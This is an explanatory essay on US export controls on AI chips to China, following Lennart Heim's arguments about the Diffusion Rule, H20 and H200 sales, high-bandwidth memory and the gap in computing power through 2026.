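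The largest known leak was a commercial sale. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found that TSMC had probably made its main chip. The sale broke two rules, because Huawei was on an American blacklist and the chip was above the performance limit. In *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a ChinaTalk interview published in January 2025, Heim said that TSMC should have noticed, because the chip measured about 600 square millimetres and any engineer can tell a chip that size from a phone chip. He suspected that TSMC's lawyers did not talk to its engineers.

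In his April essay he estimated that a Chinese intermediary had obtained about 3 million of these chips for Huawei, equal in computing power to about a million H100s. By comparison, estimates of smuggled chips usually ran to tens of thousands. He listed other failures. Chinese firms had stockpiled several years' worth of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip, because news of a ban leaked five months early. Blacklisted companies had built physical bridges to neighbouring factories that were not on the list, which gave them access to the equipment inside.

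Heim took these cases as reasons to enforce the rules better, and blamed a shortage of technical knowledge in Washington. He would ask job candidates how they would evade the controls if they were China, and few mentioned cloud computing. His critics can use the same cases to argue that governments will always be too slow. The cases support both readings, although TSMC's was one company's mistake that a basic check would have caught, so it is weaker evidence than smuggling of what enforcement can achieve.

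### DeepSeek and reasoning models

By the time of the January interview, DeepSeek had released a model that came close to the best American ones. Heim gave two reasons to disagree with the many people who concluded that the controls had failed. First, the United States had lost a year to the loophole, and DeepSeek had reportedly bought 20,000 A100s before the rules tightened and probably some H800s afterwards. Second, China already had enough chips to build such a model. Leading systems needed about 20,000 chips at the time, and Heim expected the shortage to matter when they needed many more, possibly millions.

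Both points are reasonable, but they make the policy hard to test, because one can use them to attribute any Chinese success to an old mistake or a delay. Heim did make a claim that people could check, which was that a country short of chips might train one excellent model but be unable to serve it to many users.

Reasoning models made this more likely because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and every step uses compute. Heim's example was a model that used to reply in one second and now takes ten. Each user then occupies the chips ten times as long, so the same data centre can serve a tenth as many people. The American rules of December 2024 fit this change because they restricted high-bandwidth memory, which Heim said matters more for running models than for training them. He did not think officials had given that as their reason.

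Heim expected the effects of a chip shortage to spread through the whole industry. A company with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and learns less. It might serve 1 million users when it could have served 10 million, which brings in less data and less money for the next generation of chips. If AI agents do part of the research, a rival with ten times the compute can also run ten times as many agents.

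Miller noted that renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States, which would be odd if chips were scarce there. He added that, apart from ByteDance, China's large technology companies had not increased their spending as Google and Microsoft had. He suggested that demand was weak because companies feared offending the government and doubted that customers would pay. Heim agreed that China had less venture capital for such bets. Weak demand would explain the low rental prices without showing that the controls had failed, but it would also mean that the controls were not yet what held Chinese companies back. Heim said there was no solid evidence yet that China could barely meet its own needs.

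Theft was another way around the controls, since whoever steals a trained model avoids the cost of training it. Heim thought American laboratories were in the "worst of both worlds" because they no longer published their methods for other American researchers to use, but their security was too weak to keep out a foreign government. Schneider objected that secrecy would drive away talented people, many of them Chinese, and that no organisation could hide everything from China for ever. Heim wanted to start with cheap measures that would not slow research, and to protect companies better from outsiders without adding barriers inside them. A thief would still need chips to run the stolen model, and would need more of them for a reasoning model.

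### The Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to deal with smuggling, foreign data centres and the theft of models in a single regulation. It published the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to the controls of 2023, which extended licensing to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The new rule covered the whole world. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Heim explained its three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy freely. China, Russia and other adversaries could buy nothing. Nearly everyone else was in the second tier, where sellers from the first tier had three options:

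- For orders below the equivalent of 1,700 H100s, they had only to notify the government.
- With an ordinary licence they could sell more, up to about 50,000 H100s per country, a total that all sellers shared.
- A large cloud company could apply to become a "universal verified end user" and then build in any second-tier country under one authorisation.

A company in the third group had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the first tier and no more than 7% in any one second-tier country. American companies had to keep half of theirs at home. An American company with a million H100s could place up to 250,000 in the second tier, including up to 70,000 in a single country. Because 70,000 is more than the country's whole allowance under ordinary licences, the rule favoured firms such as Microsoft over local ones. Heim saw this as an advantage for the United States because he trusted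 Microsoft more than a state-backed company in the Gulf to know who was using the chips.

The allowances were large by the standards of 2023. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation 1,700 of them complete about 10^25 FLOP in six months. When Heim spoke to Wiblin, he had wanted training runs of that size to require a licence. Fifty thousand H100s could complete about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the same time.

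Verified companies also had to account for their chips twice a year, accept inspections and protect the models stored on them. Heim said one way to check a chip's location is to measure how long signals take to travel between it and computers in known places. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, said a single visit is not enough. In his example, Nvidia had reportedly inspected a data centre and found its chips in place, but the owners then packed up everything and shipped it out.

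The rule also restricted the export of unpublished model weights, the files that contain a trained model, if training had taken more than 10^26 FLOP. It barely restricted the renting of computing power. In *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Heim said that people everywhere could still use AI models and most computing power remotely. The rule determined where the chips would be and who could switch them off. Talking to Wiblin in 2023, Heim had made a similar proposal, to send chips only to countries that would enforce rules on their use.

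### Allies, substitutes and self-reliance

Critics thought the rule would alienate the countries it put in the second tier, which included some members of the European Union and NATO. Heim replied on Lawfare that "the numbers matter here", because most countries had never planned a cluster of 100,000 chips and would notice no difference. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, who broadly supported the rule, answered that perception matters too, because the United States was publicly telling sovereign countries that it would determine the future of AI. Heim conceded that the first tier was too rigid and wanted published conditions for joining it.

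*The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a slower kind of damage, in which second-tier countries would gradually build enough of their own technology to depend less on Washington, rather than rebel. They would also have reason to favour open models, because the rule exempted published weights. Heim's argument about numbers does not answer this, since a country may look for other suppliers long before it reaches its limit.

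Heim doubted that China, the obvious other supplier, could take over the market soon. Huawei's best chip was about four years behind Nvidia's and had worse software, and China needed all the chips it could make. In a database of AI models, he found that only two of the roughly 250 with known hardware had been trained on Huawei's chips. A colleague's search of data centres around the world found few Chinese chips. This was good evidence about January 2025, but it could not show what would happen once the rule gave buyers a reason to switch. Heim made the same point on ChinaTalk, where he said the most likely way for the policy to fail was for officials to assume that because China could not fill the gap now, it never would.

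The criticism that matters most for the controls as a whole is that they push China to make its own chips. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) lists a fully self-reliant supply chain among the goals Chinese policymakers now have an incentive to pursue. Egan thought China was already doing all it could, so one more rule would change little. Goodrich answered that the whole policy depends on the equipment controls and would collapse like "a house of cards" without them. In 2023, Heim had been surest of the equipment controls. If those controls hold, China could still lack the machines to make advanced chips in large numbers, however much it wants to be self-reliant.

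Three days after President Trump's inauguration, Heim discussed the Diffusion Rule on AI Summer's *Lennart Heim on the AI diffusion rule* (2025), including whether the new administration would keep it. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, so nobody learned how it would have worked. Egan had expected Trump to prefer agreements with individual countries, and that same week his administration announced AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

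### Equal models, unequal compute

In his April 2025 essay, Heim predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year and argued that this would matter less than people feared. He made the same case in May on Exponential View, Azeem Azhar's technology podcast. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, he wrote, but it cannot make many or make them cheaply. Even American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train their best models. He estimated that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, and so could put ten times as many AI "employees" to work across its economy.

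His reasons for supporting the controls had changed since 2023, when he told Wiblin that they might calm a race and make it easier to slow down. Now he wanted the United States to use its advantage to transform its economy and lead the world in deploying AI. Schneider had pointed out the difficulty with this goal in January. The Biden administration had always told China that the controls were meant to protect national security, not to hold back Chinese growth, but limiting a technology that drives growth does both. Heim accepted that export controls are blunt and cannot restrict only the dangerous uses of such a general technology.

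The prediction about models was roughly right, but the tie did not last. According to Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them*, the overall lead has changed hands more than once since early 2025. In December 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. Gradient Flow also finds a large American lead in coding agents that does not appear to be shrinking.

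The gap in compute remains much wider. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan 2026). Microsoft alone had spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chan attributed the gap partly to the export controls and partly to a lack of capital.

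Schneider discussed Heim's theme in July 2026 as a guest on CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. A summary of the episode, StationLM's *Jordan Schneider Thinks the Real AI Race Is About Compute, Not Models* (2026), puts China's disadvantage in chip production at 10- to 12-fold, whereas Heim's tenfold figure was for chips already in use. If both estimates are right, China's own factories are not closing the gap, and China can catch up only by buying or renting chips from abroad.

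## The ChinaTalk debate on selling the H20 chip to China

In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H20, an AI chip it had banned in April. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, released on 13 August, Schneider asked Heim and Chris Miller what the reversal meant. Heim opposed the sale, though he thought some of the arguments for it were fair.

### A chip designed around the rules

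Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the October 2023 controls, which limited a chip's arithmetic speed but not its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it reads and writes its memory. Nvidia cut the arithmetic speed and added the best high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it could get. By Heim's figures, the H20 is about seven times slower at arithmetic than the H100 and 14 times slower than Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. But it has six units of HBM to the H100's five, and its bandwidth is 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.2 for Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C.

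The H20 went on sale in early 2024. Heim said many Biden officials wanted to stop the sales but ran out of time. The Trump administration stopped them in April 2025 with "is-informed" letters, which tell a company directly that it needs a licence, without the slow process of writing a rule. Heim called this a big success. The administration reversed this decision in July, and in August it granted licences in return for 15% of the revenue. President Trump said he had asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, for 20% and settled for 15%. Trump also called the H20 "obsolete" and said Huawei had a similar chip.

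A Lawfare podcast that month noted that the payment looked like an export tax, which the US Constitution forbids. Heim objected instead that export controls were supposed to protect national security, which he didn't think should be for sale. He would have accepted the deal if China had given up something that made the United States safer. Schneider suggested the government could at least have spent the money on drones for Taiwan or on catching chip smugglers.

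### Why memory matters for long answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If the weights take up 80 gigabytes, an H20 can read them 50 times a second and an Ascend 910C 40 times, which limits a single answer to 50 tokens a second on the H20 and 40 on the Ascend. If a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens of intermediate steps, the user waits at least 200 seconds with the H20 and 250 with the Ascend, however fast either chip does arithmetic.

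Training is different because the chip processes many tokens each time it reads the weights, so its speed is usually limited by arithmetic. (Serving many users at once has some of the same effect.) Miller concluded that a government should limit FLOP/s if it wants to stop China from training leading models, and memory bandwidth if it wants to constrain the use of models. Heim agreed that the H20 was a poor chip for training, but said that reasoning models had made it more valuable since its launch and that developers now used the text those models generate to train the next ones. He doubted that any rule could precisely separate training from use for long.

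### Counting the chips two ways

Heim thought people argued too much about the quality of the chips and too little about their number. "If I could ask for one thing, please reduce the quantity," he said. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips a year. Nvidia might sell a million H20s, five times as many.

How much computing power China would gain depends on the chips' performance as well as their number. TBPN Digest's *Lennart Heim on the Nvidia-Huawei gap* (2025), which summarises an interview from the same week, puts the Ascend 910C at about 80% of an H100's performance. That figure makes it possible to compare the two supplies on arithmetic performance as well as memory.

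| Measure | One million H20s | 200,000 Ascend 910Cs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 4 million TB/s | 0.64 million TB/s | 6.3 |
| Arithmetic (16-bit) | 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 0.9 |

TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) lists the H20's speed as 296 trillion FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers, so the table uses half that figure. For the Ascend, the table uses 80% of the H100's 10^15 FLOP/s.

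The sale would have given China about six times as much memory bandwidth as Huawei could supply in a year, but slightly less arithmetic performance. Heim's alarm about quantity is therefore well founded if the worry is that Chinese companies will run reasoning models for millions of users. If the worry is large training runs, the sale would have roughly doubled the year's supply, which is still a large increase but much smaller than the one in bandwidth. At the low end of Nvidia's plans, 700,000 chips, the sale would have supplied 4.4 times Huawei's bandwidth and 0.6 times its arithmetic performance.

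Both comparisons probably make Huawei's chips look better than they are. Heim said the chips overheat and their software is behind. He pointed out that AMD, Nvidia's American rival, matches Nvidia's specifications but has less than 5% of the market.

### The case for selling

Miller said both sides wanted the United States to lead in AI but disagreed about how. The simplest argument for selling was money. Huang expected about $15 billion a year from China, which would bring the government $2.25 billion. The chip was also far from Nvidia's best.

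The argument about dependence is that selling the H20 keeps Chinese developers on Nvidia's CUDA software, which they use to write programs for its chips. Switching to Huawei's equivalent is painful. Such software improves as more people use it, so each Chinese developer who stays with Nvidia leaves Huawei with fewer users and less revenue. Companies such as Alibaba have shareholders to satisfy and would rather buy the better chip, but a ban removes that choice and aligns their interests with those of Huawei and the Chinese state. Lutnick spoke of getting China "addicted" to American technology, which Washington could later threaten to withhold.

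The technology analyst Ben Thompson added that China would be less likely to start a war in Taiwan if it depended on chips TSMC made there. Schneider replied that chips would rank about twelfth among a Chinese leader's concerns, and that a large American lead in AI might itself discourage an invasion. Miller noted that most of the advanced chips China gets from Taiwan go into phones and computers. Heim gave Thompson's point a little weight, but said Chinese companies could already have TSMC make almost any chip except AI chips, so the H20 would add little to China's existing dependence.

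### Heim's answers

Heim did not believe that lost sales would hold Huawei back for long, because China treats its chip industry as "an existential priority". Phone sales also fund much of the progress in chipmaking. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, uses its newest production methods for Huawei's phones first and can then apply them to AI chips. Heim conceded that Huawei's software would suffer if fewer people used it, but Chinese companies were already buying Huawei's Ascend chips in case Washington cut off American chips again.

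He described the move away from CUDA as a one-time effort, which Google had made when it switched to its own processors. Google's switch shows that the move is possible, but Google is one of the richest companies in the world and employs its own chip designers, so a Chinese start-up may find it much harder.

Heim also rejected the idea that American chips spread American influence. He would gladly export AI systems that do not repeat Communist Party propaganda, but a chip runs whatever its owner wants, and "there are no values, no constraints that come with selling chips". A tracking function would not help much either, because even if Nvidia could prove that a chip was in a Tencent data centre, the Chinese army could still use it remotely.

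Heim's alternative was to rent the chips to Chinese companies through the cloud. This would address the argument about revenue, because Nvidia and the cloud providers would both make money. It would also keep some leverage, because a provider could still cut off a customer with military links. It does less about Heim's main concern, because a Chinese laboratory would get the computing power either way.

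Heim cited Volkswagen's "love affair with China" as an example of how dependence tends to end. Decades of sales there had not stopped the Chinese carmaker BYD, and he expected Volkswagen's share to be low in future, though he granted that it had made a lot of money in the meantime. He was more nervous about selling AI chips than cars because the buyer gains computing power during those years, which could matter if AI advances quickly.

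Heim most wanted to keep chipmaking machines out of China, followed by HBM and then finished chips. He joked that news of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines going to China would give him a heart attack. HBM was already under export controls, and Chinese negotiators had reportedly asked for it. In their place, Heim would have asked for it too, ahead of H20s, because HBM would make Huawei's own chips better and help Huawei compete with Nvidia in other countries, whereas an H20 adds to China's computing power for a few years.

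Heim admitted that the sale would matter little if AI turns out not to be decisive within about five years. Chips improve so fast that nobody would care about H20s by then, and Washington could take the money now and refuse to sell better chips later. He thought AI could well be "a really big deal in the next three to four years", but he was uncertain and preferred to guard against the worse outcome.

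### What China bought

After Washington's decision in July, China's security ministry warned the public about spying through foreign chips, the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "kill switches", and state television ran a report on hidden access. Miller thought the officials might be genuinely afraid, trying to help Huawei, or pressing Nvidia for better terms. Schneider was sure that demand would last. Heim said companies had ignored earlier official guidance against the H20 and were buying it by the million.

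That expectation was wrong. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, Nvidia lost its entire Chinese market share before Washington approved a stronger chip. Heim judged the companies' demand correctly but underestimated how far Beijing would go to restrain it.

The stronger chip was the H200. Boak (2025) reported the decision on 8 December 2025 in *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’*. The government's share rose to 25%, collected as an import duty when the chips pass through the United States for inspection. TechInsights calls the H200 13 times as fast as the H20, but its H200 figure includes a speedup from skipping zeros in calculations. Without that speedup, the H200 is about seven times as fast as the H20, as is the H100.

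In August, Heim had commented on Trump's idea of selling China a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30% to 50%. He said such a cut meant almost nothing, and that a chip for China should be about seven times worse than the best. By his figures, the H200 is about half as fast as a Blackwell, so policy moved well away from what he wanted. Blackwell chips remained under export controls. A House committee voted in January 2026 to ban their sale to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026).

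Beijing then held back the H200 as well. Within days of Trump's announcement, David Sacks, the White House adviser who had backed the sales as a way to challenge Huawei, said the Chinese were "rejecting our chips" (Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025)). Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate among Chinese commentators over whether to buy the chips and advance faster or go without them. In July 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)).

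AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. Together they can do about four times as much arithmetic as the million H20s in the 2025 debate. Several Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training but should run their models on Chinese processors. Heim had said in 2025 that if he governed China, he would make sure Huawei sold every chip it could produce and fill the rest of the demand with Nvidia's. Beijing also put Chinese chips first, but it restricted Nvidia's much more than he had suggested.

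These events support his claim that China would pursue its own chips whatever Washington sold. The Chinese government kept out a better product that its companies wanted, even as the price of an H200 server in mainland China roughly tripled in a year. It is unclear whether it would have done so without the earlier bans. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that Chinese companies benefited from the restrictions.

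The claim about software is harder to judge. High prices suggest that Chinese developers still want Nvidia's products, but this could be because switching is expensive or because Huawei cannot make enough chips.

Heim's point about quantity also applies to weaker chips, because a limit on each chip does not restrict how many a company can buy. He had expected Nvidia to offer a weaker chip that needed no licence, with memory bandwidth below 1.4 TB/s. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have since ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules. If those cards come close to the 1.4 TB/s limit, their combined bandwidth is about 4.2 million TB/s, slightly more than that of a million H20s.

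### Huawei's output and its memory problem

Heim's ranking of memory above finished chips has held up well. Huawei had obtained about 2.9 million main chips from TSMC. Each Ascend 910C uses two, so Huawei had enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs, or seven years of production at the 2025 rate. Output was instead limited by high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

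Epoch AI reached the same conclusion in 2026. It estimated that Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly three times to nine. Together, the 2028 figures give Nvidia a lead of about 100 times, so with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home, it would reach only about 11%. These are forecasts, but they are a strong reason to restrict China's access to HBM more tightly than its access to an older chip.

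### The disputes of November 2026

On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's family in one quarter and had stopped shipping them (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). Two days later the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records showing that the Commerce Department approved sales of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested (Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026)). The records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)), so they don't show how many chips China received.

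Huang had resigned the week before, after leaks about a relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The administration was also divided over how strict to be, and *Bessent vs Lutnick* (2026) describes the public quarrel. On 16 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's department and the White House wrote new rules covering third countries and rented chips, which Lutnick's Commerce Department would normally write.

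The financial argument for selling has also weakened. In spring 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, quoted Huang as saying that Nvidia would be unable to meet customers' demand. A company that can sell everything it makes gains less from another market, and making chips for China may leave fewer for American buyers.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how each policy would affect the American lead in computing power. In one scenario, Washington makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, much as Heim had proposed. The lead then falls from seven times in 2027 to five or three times in 2030, depending on how quickly Chinese production grows. In the other scenario, Washington cancels the H200 licences and enforces its rules on smuggling and remote access. The lead in 2027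 doubles from six times to twelve, and by 2030 it is seventeen times if Chinese production grows slowly or five times if it grows quickly.

Strict controls with fast Chinese growth thus produce the same fivefold lead as deal-making with slow growth. By 2030, China's ability to make chips matters about as much as Washington's decision to sell them, which is a good reason to prioritize equipment and memory. The sales matter most in 2027, and how important that year is depends on the question Heim left open. Rhodium Group raises the same question about AI systems that build their own successors, which it thinks may be near. Such systems could give the leader a lasting advantage, or their effects could arrive gradually.
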